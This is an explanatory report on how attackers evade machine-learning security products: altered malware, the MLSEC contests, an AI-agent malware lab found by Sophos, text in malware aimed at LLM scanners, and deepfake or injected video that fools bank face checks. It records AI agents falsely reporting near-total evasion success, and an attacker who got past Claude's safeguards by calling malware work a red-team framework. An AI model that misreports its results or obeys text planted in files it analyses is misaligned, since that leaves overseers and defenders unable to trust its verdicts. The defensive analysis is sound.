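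The 89% figure may be too high for a real attack. The published method calculates changes to the list of features and simplifies the effect of added text. Kaspersky did not report running the altered files. An outsider would have to produce a working file with the calculated features, which is harder.

Kaspersky then tried three defences. Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's scores, produced a model that was still easy to fool. Adding random content to files during training did not help. The third method ran each file through the network several times with random parts switched off, since altered files tend to get less consistent scores. It caught half of the altered malware but also wrongly flagged about 10% of the unaltered malware as altered. Kaspersky gave no figure for clean files, but a 10% error rate on them would be 10,000 times what its threshold allowed.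 Kaspersky also suggested monotonic networks, in which added content can never make a file look safer, but reported no results for them.

Kaspersky published an attack without a working fix. It wrote that a mistake by the model would not by itself let malware through, because the product has other layers. It did not report testing the altered files against those layers. Alexey Antonov, Kaspersky's lead data scientist, has said that such weaknesses are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs.

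Kaspersky's team attacked a model it had built to resemble its product models, but public registers describe a more direct test. AVID (2023), a database of AI flaws, records that the team attacked "one of Kaspersky's antimalware ML models". The mistake is understandable, because Kaspersky's article announces an attack on its product models and only later explains the substitution.

### Palo Alto Networks' traffic detectors

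In 2020, Palo Alto Networks tested a model that recognises command-and-control traffic, the messages that malware on an infected computer exchanges with its operator. According to PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, the team trained a substitute on about 60 million message headers. The substitute detected about 99% of malicious traffic and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of the rest. It was more than 99% confident that a known malicious header was malicious, but after the team removed optional parts of the header, the model rated it harmless with more than 80% confidence. The record includes no success rate across many samples and describes no fix.

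The same team also bypassed a detector of the machine-generated domain names that some malware uses to reach its operator. According to PromptRiskDB's *Botnet Domain Generation Algorithm (DGA) Detection Evasion*, the technique can evade most detectors of this type.

Unit 42, the company's threat research group, has described a defence for a related detector, which recognises traffic from PowerShell Empire, a tool that both hired testers and criminals use to control compromised computers. Because an operator can change the appearance of Empire's traffic almost at will, Unit 42 wrote a program that varied the settings at random and generated new traffic for training. Its article claims that the retrained model is "guaranteed to have a good detection rate" on such traffic, but gives no rate from before or after the training. The training gave extra weight to the generated traffic, but this does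 not guarantee that the model will detect traffic that differs from it.

### Malicious scripts rewritten by a language model

In December 2024, Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* presented an attack on the company's own detector of malicious JavaScript. A large language model rewrote each script in small ways meant to preserve its behavior. At each step, the testers scored several versions, discarded any that behaved differently from the original, and kept the one the detector rated least malicious. They did not use the detector's weights, but they had unlimited access to its exact scores, as Lei and colleagues had with Chrome's filter. In a trial on a few hundred scripts, the attack changed the detector's verdict from malicious to harmless 88% of the time.

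Unit 42 gave detailed results for one phishing script. Rewriting the script lowered its score from almost 1 to less than 0.01. Thirteen of VirusTotal's engines had detected the original, but none detected the rewritten version, even four days later. However, the company chose this example itself, and for the other scripts it reported only that detections fell significantly.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributed to the trial's results. Unit 42 found that the model's scripts looked more natural than those from an ordinary tool for disguising code, by a measure of how random the text is, but it did not compare how often each kind of script evaded detection. In the 2018 test by Anderson and colleagues, random changes had done about as well as a trained program.

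To fix the detector, Unit 42 had the language model rewrite phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier into 10,000 new samples, and added them to its training data. The retrained detector caught 10% more of the real malicious scripts from 2022 and later, and the company put it into its web filtering service. The 10% figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If the old detector caught half of the newer scripts, the retrained one could have caught 55% or 60%.

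The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024) presented the 10,000 scripts as a threat in its headline, although the company had made them to train its own detector and did not report how many evaded it.

### Gmail's file sorter

Google ran the most direct vendor test. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the system that checks Gmail attachments for malware. A model called Magika identifies each file's type, and Gmail then sends the file to a scanner specialised for that type. Google has released Magika as open source, so an attacker can study it without inside knowledge.

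The researchers altered malicious files so that Magika mistook their type and Gmail sent them to an unsuitable scanner, though the specialised scanners themselves were not at fault. Chrome's rule-based phishing filter had a similar weakness because its small model decided what Google's servers would examine. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that the team also developed a defence, which Google deployed in Gmail, and measured its effect on the attack's success.

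| Test | What the attacker used | Result of the attack | Response | Result after the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky's malware network, 2021 | The whole model, or features and verdicts | About 89% of detected malware passed; similar without the model | Distillation; random additions in training | Still easy to fool |
| Palo Alto Networks' traffic model, 2020 | A substitute model and its answers | Altered traffic passed; no rate given | None reported | None reported |
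| Palo Alto Networks' script detector, 2024 | The exact score after each rewrite | 88% of scripts passed | Retraining on 10,000 rewritten scripts | 10% more real scripts detected; no new rewrites tested |
| Gmail's file sorter, 2025 | An openly available model | Malware went to an unsuitable scanner | New defence, now in Gmail | Measured against the attack |

### The MLSEC contests

Security companies have also sponsored a contest for outsiders to attack models, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), which ran every year from 2019 to 2022. Microsoft was among the sponsors from 2020. The contestants did not attack the sponsors' products.

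Endgame, where Anderson worked, co-sponsored the 2019 contest. In his 2017 talk *Bot Vs Bot Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, Anderson had attacked a model he marked "for demo purposes only". The contest also used open models. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received the code and parameters of three of them and had to alter 50 malicious files without breaking them.

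Contestants earned a point each time one of their files evaded a model, up to 150 points in total. About 70 people registered, and 11 of them beat at least one model. William Fleshman, who had led the 2018 test of four antivirus products, was the first to reach 150. His entry relied on adding parts of harmless programs to the files, a technique his own models had resisted in 2018. *Machine learning evasion contest*, by MRG Effitas, a testing company that helped run the event, reports that such additions also fooled some commercial machine-learning engines. Ordinary signatures still caught most of the files that contestants had changed only by adding data at the end.

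In 2020 contestants could also submit detectors. Each had to catch at least 90% of malware with a false positive rate of at most 1%, and only two qualified. Attackers saw only whether a detector flagged a file. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch et al., 2020) describes the winning detector, which combined several models, signatures and checks for content in unused parts of a file. It flagged a file if any component did, or if the file closely resembled one it had already caught. Of contestants' altered files that still worked, 23% evaded this detector, compared with 58% for the other entry and 94% for the organisers' baseline.

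Entries that used a search program to add harmless content never got past the winning detector. One team got all 50 files through by hiding the malicious program, in encoded form, inside another program. The detector could not read the hidden program because it never ran the files. This old trick works whether or not the detector uses machine learning. The 23% figure does not show what a product could achieve, because the contest allowed a thousand times as many false positives as Kaspersky's threshold does.

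The organisers' own experiment with ten of the files supports the same conclusion. In CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), the average share of VirusTotal engines that detected the files fell from 79% to 62% after the winning team's changes. Simple repackaging that didn't target any model lowered it to 53%.

In 2021, the top contestants still got between 25 and 32 of the 50 files past all six detectors, although the overall evasion rate looked much better for the defenders. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reported that almost 90,000 submissions evaded the best detectors less than 0.2% of the time, a rate that counts every failed attempt.

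The best detectors also did well partly because they flagged nearly everything. Kaspersky, which had entered as an attacker, submitted ordinary programs such as Notepad and found that the winning detector classified most clean files as malicious. It suspected that the organisers had checked for false positives with the same public data that the contestants used for training, so a detector could pass the check and still be useless on a customer's computer.

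Kaspersky's team also tried the method that had got 89% of malware past a model in its own laboratory in 2021. The altered files got past the models that the team had trained, but five of the six contest detectors, which other people had built, still caught them. The other detector was poor at detecting malware anyway. Manual changes worked better but broke some of the files, and the team finished sixth in the contest.

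### What insiders miss and what they leave out

The 2021 contest included a phishing track with seven models that CUJO AI built for it. CUJO AI's testers, who knew something about how the models worked, needed about 5,000 queries to get all ten phishing pages past all seven. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) reports that the winning team, from Kaspersky, needed 320. The comparison slightly overstates the winners' advantage, because the contest broke ties in favor of fewer queries and the testers had no reason to limit theirs. Still, the winners drew on years of looking at real phishing pages, and another contestant made over 110,000 queries and scored three points out of 70.

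Inside knowledge helps in other ways. The team that won both malware tracks in 2021 had an advantage as attackers because one of the detectors was its own. A vendor can measure which features caused a failure, as Kaspersky did, and check a repair before customers receive it. It can also test dangerous files without leaking them, and no licence stops it from naming its product. However, outsiders can learn more than they used to. Elze (2026) argues in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* that language models now make it much easier to take defensive products apart.

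Vendors probably keep most of what they learn from these tests private. *We Attack Our Own Models First*, from the email security company Abnormal AI, describes engineers looking for a model's blind spots before release, including with attacks that score just under the detection threshold. The company can fix weaknesses found at this stage without disclosing them. Neither Kaspersky nor Unit 42 reported how many of its altered files would have got past the complete product, the figure customers most need.

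Vendors have good reason to publish an attack together with its fix, because an attack alone would worry customers and help competitors. Published tests therefore probably overstate how often vendors manage to repair their models. Unit 42's article, for example, warns that criminals could use language models to disguise scripts, then says that the company's filtering service has a detector trained to catch them. Contests also offer publicity. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* celebrates an executive's 133 points in the 2019 contest.

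Tests on open models, by contrast, overstate how easily commercial products can be bypassed, as the results of Song and colleagues had already suggested. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that 98.4% of the malware an open model had detected got past it after alteration, but that most leading antivirus engines on VirusTotal resisted the altered malware fairly well.

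### Whether retraining holds up

Unit 42's 10% improvement is evidence that training on generated samples helps detect ordinary malware, because the test scripts were real and newer than the training data. It is weak evidence that retraining protects against the attack itself, because the company did not report running the language model against the retrained detector. Miao and colleagues also reported no attack on a retrained version of Chrome's image model.

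Academic researchers have run the missing test by attacking their own models again after retraining them, with mixed results. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) used *MAB-Malware*, the program by Song and colleagues, to attack detectors for three malware families. It evaded them at rates between 77% and 96%. After one round of retraining on the altered files, the evasion rate for one of the families was still 90%. Repeating the attack and the retraining restored detection within three to five rounds. However, every attack came from the same program, which has a fixed set of possible changes. Retraining can eventually cover all of these, but criminals can invent new ones.

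*Mal-D2GAN* (2025) retrained both the detectors and the attackers. The researchers tested several common types of model against three programs that generate altered malware. After five rounds of retraining, the models detected all the altered samples. The researchers then retrained the three programs against the updated models. One model, a random forest, detected only 0.29% of the new samples from the researchers' own program and 17% of those from an older one, but still detected 100% of those from the third.

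The organisers of MLSEC's phishing track made a different kind of repair by changing what some of their models read. In 2021, contestants evaded the models by encoding the real page and letting the browser restore it, because the models read only the page's source. For the next contest, the organisers trained some of the models on the page as rebuilt by the browser, and CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that the earlier attacks no longer worked. The new input made the encoding irrelevant, whereas more samples of encoded pages would have taught the old models to recognise particular encodings.

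Palo Alto Networks has since encountered the same limit with scripts. In a later proof of concept, its Unit 42 team had a language model supply the malicious code after the page had opened, and the browser then assembled it. To defend against this attack, Unit 42 recommends monitoring what the code does as it runs in the browser.

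## What malware operators have been seen doing

Unit 42's rewritten scripts, like most of the altered files described so far, came from researchers. Companies that investigate break-ins can report what attackers do, though they usually see only the files left on a victim's computer. In 2026 they described a ransomware operator who tested malware against complete security products, and malware authors who put text in their files to mislead the language models that analysts use. None of these reports shows an attacker fooling a model that was protecting a real victim.

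### A ransomware operator's laboratory

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company, which sells EDR software, found an attacker developing and testing malware on a computer connected to one of its customers. According to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, an unfamiliar computer appeared in the customer's Sophos account and raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder. The attacker had apparently installed a real copy of Sophos' software to test the malware against, and the copy was reporting back to Sophos.

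The folder contained tools that disguised malware's network traffic as ordinary web requests, controlled infected computers through the messaging service Telegram, and hid malicious code in legitimate Windows programs that still worked normally. Sophos also found a code repository that recorded how the attacker worked.

Of the laboratory's four virtual machines, one ran Sophos' EDR software, one ran CrowdStrike's, one had no EDR software and served as a control, and one was a server for controlling computers after a break-in. Sophos lists Microsoft's Defender as a third product under test but describes no separate machine for it. Defender may have been tested on the control machine, which ran Windows Server 2022, because that system normally comes with Defender's antivirus.

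The attacker programmed in Cursor, an editor with built-in AI, and divided the work among about a dozen AI agents, which are language models that can use other software. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set the rules for the rest. Another tested the malware on the EDR products, and others set up the virtual machines, wrote documentation or looked for ways to keep the operation hidden. The attacker also instructed the agents to read security researchers' articles, pick out the techniques, reproduce them in the laboratory and report the results. Some ideas seem to have come from articles by Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks, which have both published attacks on their own detectors. Sophos does not identify the articles.

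The main tool wrapped malware in encryption and other disguises, producing a new Windows program each time. The attacker and the agents used it to build nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 evasion techniques. They tried the results on the machines, investigated why a product had detected a file, changed the code and tried again. A person reviewed the work along the way, and Sophos found no AI inside the malware. The techniques were familiar, but Sophos estimates that the agents reduced weeks of work to days.

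The attacker was trying to defeat whole products, not a specific machine-learning model. A module that evaded detection might have lowered a model's score, avoided a fixed rule or been unfamiliar to the product, and the attacker had little reason to care which. Analysts can rarely prove this kind of crude black-box evasion, but here Sophos could examine the computer where the attacker had left the development tools and test records.

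### The agents' claim of success

The agents' early reports recorded many failures. After several rounds of changes, the agents claimed in their documentation that the modules got past the EDR products almost every time. Sophos doubted this because the test output did not clearly support it. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* quotes Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, who thought that hallucination, the tendency of language models to present false statements as fact, had probably played a part.

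Broken malware is another possible cause. A program that crashes when it starts may raise no alert, and an agent that treats silence as success would count it as a bypass. The control machine could have exposed such cases if the agents checked whether the program worked there. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (2026), Selena Larson, a threat researcher at Proofpoint, says faulty code is common in malware written with AI. She says the company frequently finds malware whose code does not work, or whose comments describe something quite different from what the code does. She was speaking generally, not about this laboratory.

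Sophos also had an interest in doubting that its product had failed almost every time. Its account of the laboratory does not include Sophos's own success rates for the modules against any of the three products, so outsiders cannot tell how often they worked.

It is also unclear what the modules achieved outside the laboratory. The introduction to Sophos' report says the operator later used the output to deploy ransomware and steal data. The case study calls the framework a production tool for real intrusions, but says only that the operator later deployed ransomware and stole data, not that the output was used to do so. Yet a summary of the findings (Sophos, 2026) credits the company's intelligence work with "defeating attacks before they made it into the wild". Both claims could be true if Sophos blocked the modules it had recovered while the operator used others, or attacked companies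 with different security software. Neither claim shows that a module got past an EDR product on a victim's computer. Pilling would not name the ransomware group because investigations were continuing, but he said it was attacking organisations around the world, including in the United States.

The attacker had described the project as a red-team framework, a tool for legitimate security testing. Sophos thinks this description was probably meant to get around Claude's safeguards against writing malware, and it has been in touch with Anthropic about the case. Claude models had refused when Zhang, a professional tester with an approved account, asked for a password-copying tool. The two requests differed, but the comparison suggests that such safeguards can block an honest tester and still let through an attacker who lies about their purpose.

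### New programs instead of altered ones

The Oak Ridge test suggested that attackers who have new malware may not need to alter old malware. AI coding tools make new programs easier to produce, but the reported cases do not show that these programs regularly escape detection.

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews the company's investigations in the year to June 2026, in which it found only three cases of attackers using AI as a tool, including the laboratory case. In another, an intruder entered a financial company through a web application on a computer that Sophos was not monitoring. The intruder had built a remote-control program with Claude as a coding agent, and Sophos recovered the source code and a record of each change. Behavioural detection flagged the program immediately when it arrived on a monitored computer. Because the program was custom, this was a better test of the behaviour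 engine than well-known malware would have been, but it is a single case, reported by the vendor itself.

In the third case, Sophos suspected that AI had written some of a ransomware group's tools, but the evidence was circumstantial. The ransomware encrypted its ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand.

Unit 42 found a similar gap between speed and success. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), it analysed more than 400 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 of them reached customers' working computers, according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. One developer had produced seven versions of the same program in six days, which Unit 42 took as a sign that a language model had helped. Palo Alto Networks' file analysis service classified all seven as malware, and its EDR product raised an alert for every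 version that ran on a computer. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells both products, and would be less likely to know about a version that neither detected.

Some malware calls a language model while running. Sophos describes PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Google's Gemini to modify its own code, and LameHug, which asked a model to write commands suited to each computer it had infected. Ukraine's computer emergency response team attributes LameHug, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. Such programs contain fewer fixed commands for a file scanner to recognise. But LameHug has to contact the company that hosts the model, and defenders can look for this traffic. Sophos had not confirmed such a case among its own customers.

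### Text written for language models

Analysts increasingly use a language model for a first look at a suspicious file. Software extracts the file's readable text and passes it to the model, which rates the file or explains what a piece of code does. Unlike the operator of the Sophos laboratory, some attackers now target the model directly by putting text intended for it in their malware.

The trick depends on how a language model receives its input. When an analyst asks whether a script is malicious, the model gets the question and the script as one sequence of text. If the script contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though it came from the analyst. Developers can mark where the file begins and train the model to treat everything after the mark as material to examine. However, the model learns this distinction from examples, and nothing in its design enforces it, so it may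 still follow an unusually worded instruction in the file. The antivirus company ESET describes the problem as a lack of dependable boundaries between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

An attacker can write text aimed at a language model without having seen the product, because the text works through its meaning. The researchers who bypassed Cylance's antivirus, by contrast, had to take the product apart to find strings that worked, and the meaning of those strings didn't matter.

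*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines 84 samples, from four families, of malware containing wording addressed to AI systems. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected them from January 2025 to July 2026. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes how Talos searches records about files, including text extracted from them and their behaviour in a sandbox, for such wording. Talos doesn't need to download or run the files, so it can search very large collections. The search finds only the kinds of wording that Talos has thought to look for, and the number of samples doesn't show how common the practice is.

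The earliest of the four families, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores, falsely telling AI systems that the script was harmless and did a simple calculation. Google's threat researchers have reported FRUITSHELL in real-world use.

Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. The scripts ranged from simple to advanced, and none was a version of FRUITSHELL. The identical wording suggests that most of these attackers had not tested the comment, because someone who had measured its effect would probably have tried to improve it. Pasting two lines into a script takes almost no effort, so an attacker might include them on the slight chance that they help.

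### How often the text worked

The best techniques that Fetterman examined steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The tests measured how a language model responds to such text, so 35% is not the share of files that got past a security product.

The effect of a 35% failure rate depends on how the product uses the model's verdict. If that verdict alone could clear a file, an attacker using the best technique would succeed about one time in three. A product could instead run three models and send the file for further checks if any of them flagged it. If the text caused each model to fail independently 35% of the time, all three would fail on only about 4% of files (0.35³). The true figure would probably be higher, since wording that works against one model may well work against another.

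Fetterman also points out that the model can only understand the text if it is readable, so defenders can always detect it. An ordinary program has little reason to assure a scanner that it is harmless, so an attacker who includes such an assurance risks exposing the malware to a simple text search. But a search for known phrases misses new ones, and a search for any text addressed to a model would produce false positives, because some legitimate software contains notes for AI coding tools.

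Other researchers have found variations on the idea, several of them in supply-chain attacks, in which criminals plant malware in software components that programmers download.

| Where the text appeared | What its author apparently wanted the model to do | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL and nine unrelated scripts | Believe a false description of the script | Fetterman |
| Spyware, reported in June 2026 | Refuse, or become confused, before reaching the malicious code | Schneier |
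| A supply-chain campaign | Ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean | ESET, citing StepSecurity |
| A package for JavaScript programmers | Run out of space before reaching the malicious code | ESET |
| A script used against a target in Ukraine | Refuse to read the rest of the file | ESET |

Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, notes that conventional detection, including fixed rules, tests for encrypted content and behavioural rules, still works on the spyware despite this text. The method threatens only products that begin by giving the file to a language model without clearly separating it from their own instructions.

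The JavaScript package contained one short phrase repeated tens of thousands of times. Its author apparently hoped this harmless repetition would fill a language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, so that the model would never examine the code that followed. ESET expects attackers to try awkwardly structured files too, because a scanner might cut them short or read only parts of them. The weakness would be in how the product handles large files, so a better-trained model would not remove it. A vendor could split long files into pieces or run further checks when an analysis is incomplete.

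### A refusal as an escape route

The script from Ukraine is the clearest sign that an established attack group expects security scanners to use language models. In September 2026, ESET reported that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, had used the script in the early stages of an attack. The script was meant to install a program that only this group uses to deliver further malware. The group had put a request for dangerous weapons information in a comment in the script. Companies train their language models to refuse such requests, and the group apparently hoped that a scanner's model would refuse and stop before it reached the malicious code.

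The attack exploits a safety feature, but it works only if the scanner handles refusals badly. A product might record a refusal as "nothing found" and let the file through, or it might send the file to a person or another detector, in which case the comment would attract attention that the script might otherwise have avoided. ESET therefore advises companies to find out what their tools do when a model refuses or fails to finish, and to treat a missing answer as a reason for more checks. It also recommends against relying on one language model alone to declare code safe.

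ESET did not report that the target used an AI scanner or that the comment had deceived one. The group may have expected the target to use one, or added the comment as a precaution. In other recent attacks, the group also checked whether analysis tools such as Wireshark, which records network traffic, were running on the computer.

### Cheaper ways past the product

Apruzzese and colleagues expected attackers to choose the strategy that takes the fewest resources, and the field reports mostly support this. The operator in the Sophos laboratory committed the most resources, but used them to test finished malware against whole products. This testing requires no knowledge of features, weights or gradients, and it accounts for every layer of the product at once.

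Other attackers sign their malware instead of changing it. The most widespread sample in Unit 42's collection posed as a recipe app and installed a backdoor, which gives an attacker hidden access. It carried a digital signature from a company named Global Tech Allies Ltd. A signature identifies the certificate holder and shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but it does not show that the file is harmless. Criminals can steal a certificate or obtain one through a company that looks legitimate. Unit 42 did not say which happened here, or whether the signature helped the file past a detector. The issuer has since revoked the certificate. Revocation can affect every file signed with a certificate, so attackers can use one only until defenders connect it with malware.

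The simplest way around a security product is to start on a computer that doesn't run it. The intruder who attacked the financial company entered through a device that Sophos did not monitor, and the custom program did not encounter a behavioural detector until it reached a protected device. Sophos observes that intrusions often start on old or unmanaged systems.

An attacker may try to disable the protection on a computer. Criminals use programs known as EDR killers, which ESET describes as attacking the security software itself. The abuse of software installers that Paganini described has the same aim. Once the sensor has stopped, malware that the model would have blocked can run unaltered. This is more useful to the attacker than altering one file, because everything that runs afterwards also goes undetected. However, the attacker must already be able to run programs on the computer, usually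 with extensive rights, and the EDR killer has to get past the detector before it can switch it off. A vendor may also notice that a computer has suddenly stopped reporting, a warning that an altered file with a harmless score would not produce.

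## Fraud rings that defeated remote face verification

An EDR killer stops a detector from receiving data, but criminals who attack remote face checks usually leave the detector running and give it false data. Police and regulators in several countries have described such attacks on systems in everyday use. Unlike the malware reports, these cases include criminals who got a fake past a working product and profited from it.

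### How a remote face check works

A bank that opens accounts through a phone app needs to know that the applicant is the person on an identity document. The applicant photographs the document, then takes a selfie or a short video in the app. One model performs the liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. The app may prompt the applicant to blink or turn their head, or the model may look for the glare and edges of a printed photo or a screen. A second model scores how similar the face is to the portrait on the document. When an existing customer approves a large transfer, the app can repeat the check against a face already on file.

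If L is the liveness score, M is the match score, and l and m are their thresholds, the check accepts a person when:

L ≥ l and M ≥ m

Both scores describe the picture, and neither shows whether the picture came from the phone's camera.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular design in which the phone takes the pictures and a trusted server verifies them. This keeps the models away from attackers, but the server can check only what the phone sends, and the phone may belong to an attacker.

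In a presentation attack, a criminal shows a fake face to the camera, for example a photo on a screen. The liveness check can look for traces of the screen in the recording. In an injection attack, the criminal feeds fake video into the software in place of the camera's signal, so there is no screen to detect. If the video shows the real customer blinking on request, the software correctly matches the face to the customer's portrait but wrongly treats the video as coming from the camera.

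*Cybercrime gangs are bypassing bank security using unauthorized tools on Telegram* (Chongluadao, 2026) retells an episode from an MIT Technology Review investigation. A worker at a money-laundering centre in Cambodia opened a banking app and chose a photo of a 30-year-old man as the profile picture. When the app asked for a live face check, he showed it a still photo of a woman who had nothing to do with the account's owner. About 90 seconds later he had access. The photo should have failed both the check for a live person and the match to the owner's face, so other software was probably sending the app a different picture.

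### The Shanghai tax invoices

The oldest case is also the best proved. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district said a group had deceived the face check on a government tax platform so that its shell company could issue false invoices to clients. China's tax authority uses invoices to track payments and fight tax evasion (The Star, 2021). According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group had operated since 2018 and issued invoices totaling 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). Its profit was in the millions of yuan.

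The group bought personal data and high-definition portraits on an online black market. It animated the portraits so the faces seemed to nod, blink and open their mouths, as liveness checks typically require. It then used a specially prepared phone that sent the video without starting the camera. One suspect said, "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera."

A printed portrait would have failed a test that required blinking. The animation solved this problem, and injecting it meant that no screen appeared in the footage. The matching model received a face made from a real photo of the right person, so a better matching model would have accepted it too.

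Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports the outcome of what is almost certainly the same case, since the district and the sum match. A court sentenced two people to jail and fined them up to 70,000 yuan ($10,836) for forging facial identification to issue the invoices. The conviction is good evidence that the platform accepted false faces, although the technical details come from a suspect's account.

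### Altered identity cards in Hong Kong

Fraudsters in Hong Kong first faked the face that verification compares with an identity document, and later attacked the document itself. In 2023, according to Lo, in *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate*, police described the first case they knew of in which criminals combined stolen identity cards with deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered images or video of a person) to cheat lenders. Fox News reported that the group had altered its members' faces to match the cards and filed at least 20 loan applications this way. Lenders approved one, for about $8,937.

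By 2025 other groups were altering the photo on the identity card to match the fraudster's face. In April, according to the South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025), police arrested eight people accused of merging their own features into the photos on lost identity cards and using the merged photos to open bank accounts. An industry blog post, Frank on Fraud's *AI Deepfakes Merged Scammers Faces On Stolen Identities*, reports 21 lost cards and 44 account applications.

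Police announced the arrest of another 22 people later that year. The South China Morning Post reported that this group had used the same method from September 2024 to April 2025, the month of the earlier arrests, so the two groups may have been linked. The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22* reports that the group sent 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms and opened 19 accounts, a success rate of 83%. Police rarely publish the number of attempts.

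The match score helps explain the high rate because it compares two pictures. In an honest application, an official took one of them, the portrait on the card. Here the fraudsters had made or altered both, so they could make them match. Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the South China Morning Post that banks do not hold identity data for all Hong Kong residents and have no way to verify everyone's face. He said a forged card and a false identity can fool an electronic check if they match.

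The rise from one success in 20 to 19 in 23 does not prove that the checks got worse. The 2023 group applied for loans, which lenders also reject for reasons such as credit history, while the later group tried to open accounts. The police may also have noticed the later group because it succeeded so often.

News reports emphasize HK$190 million ($24.4 million), which The Standard describes as proceeds of the scheme. The Hong Kong Government's *Measures to tackle identity theft of members of public*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2026, connects this money with stooge accounts, whose holders were among the 23 people police had arrested by then. Stooge accounts normally belong to real people who lend them to criminals, so opening them may not have involved a deepfake. The loans and credit cards obtained with the altered cards involved about HK$220,000, roughly a thousandth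 of the larger sum.

Hong Kong's banking regulator told banks in a circular (HKMA (2025)) that it was closely monitoring deepfake methods aimed at their identity checks, and it listed workshops and a test environment for AI tools among its responses. In a 2026 reply, the government maintained that existing measures "have been effective at validating customers' identities". That may be true for most ordinary applications, but the 23 fraudulent ones are evidence against it.

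The government also plans to check customers' identity cards against immigration records. A customer's phone would read the card's chip through iAM Smart, the city's digital identity service, and the system would compare the data with those records, so an altered portrait would have to match the official one. The authorities plan to start testing this for remote account opening in 2026. Registration for iAM Smart is voluntary, and about 4.5 million people had registered by the end of May.

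### Videos of hired account holders in Vietnam

Cases from Vietnam suggest that a trustworthy reference doesn't stop an injection that uses the right person's face. Vietnamese banks have a better reference than those in Hong Kong. By 31 July 2026, the industry had checked the biometric data of more than 167.8 million individual customer records against chip-based identity cards or the national identity app, according to the State Bank of Vietnam. Since July 2024, customers have also needed a biometric check to transfer more than 10 million dong (about $390) in a banking app, according to *Camera bị chèn dữ liệu giả như thế nào?* (2026) in Báo Công Thành Phố Hồ Chí Minh, the Ho Chi Minh City police newspaper.

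VietnamPlus' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering* describes how a group used AI-generated videos of account holders to pass the face checks required for some bank transfers. Police in Thai Binh province brought a case against 21 people over an illegal gambling website. The group had hired people to open bank accounts, and a ringleader in Taiwan moved the gamblers' money through those accounts. Police estimated that the group laundered more than 1 trillion dong ($39.2 million) this way between September 2024 and April 2025. They froze over 500 of the accounts.

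In a separate case in Ninh Binh province, Biometric Update reported 14 arrests, about 1,000 frozen accounts and a similar sum. The organisers had asked the people they hired to provide a 30-second video when opening the accounts.

These account holders were accomplices, and each could have passed the face check honestly. With the videos, someone else could use hundreds of accounts without calling the owners for every large transfer. The bank wanted to know that the owner was present and approved the payment, but the face match could confirm only that the face was the owner's.

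### Bypass software for sale

In 2026, Vietnamese police reported thefts from people who had not cooperated with the thieves. VTC News' *Mua bán phần mềm vượt dữ liệu sinh trắc học* reports that thieves in Hanoi took over the phone numbers of 16 people between 7 and 10 March, entered their bank accounts and stole more than 14 billion dong (about $530,000). The Hanoi police newspaper, An ninh Thủ đô, reports in *Đảm bảo an toàn tài sản của người dân, doanh nghiệp* that they used software that got past the banks' biometric checks. This is plausible, because stealing that much through transfers of 10 million dong or less, which need no face check, would have taken about 1,400 transfers in four days.

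Police traced the software to people who sold it, either separately or installed on devices, and charged nine people from two groups. An ninh Thủ đô's *Xóa đường dây mua bán phần mềm* says the leader of one group bought the source code from a foreigner through Telegram and used AI tools to adapt and translate it. His group charged about 3.2 million dong (about $120) for a prepared device, and the other group advertised devices at about 20 million dong. Investigators determined that the thieves had used some of the cheaper devices, and the thefts are the evidence that the bypass worked. Most of the accused are charged with supplying it.

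In June, police in Thanh Hoa province charged and detained eight people in another case. Tiền Phong's *Thủ đoạn 'qua mặt' sinh trắc học* reports that two of them had collected and traded more than 1,000 bank accounts since September 2025 and earned billions of dong. When a bank asked for a face scan, their software blocked the phone's camera and supplied a portrait of the account holder from the phone's stored photos. As reported, the method didn't need a deepfake. If a single still picture was enough, the liveness check was weak or absent, but the software may have done more to the picture than police described.

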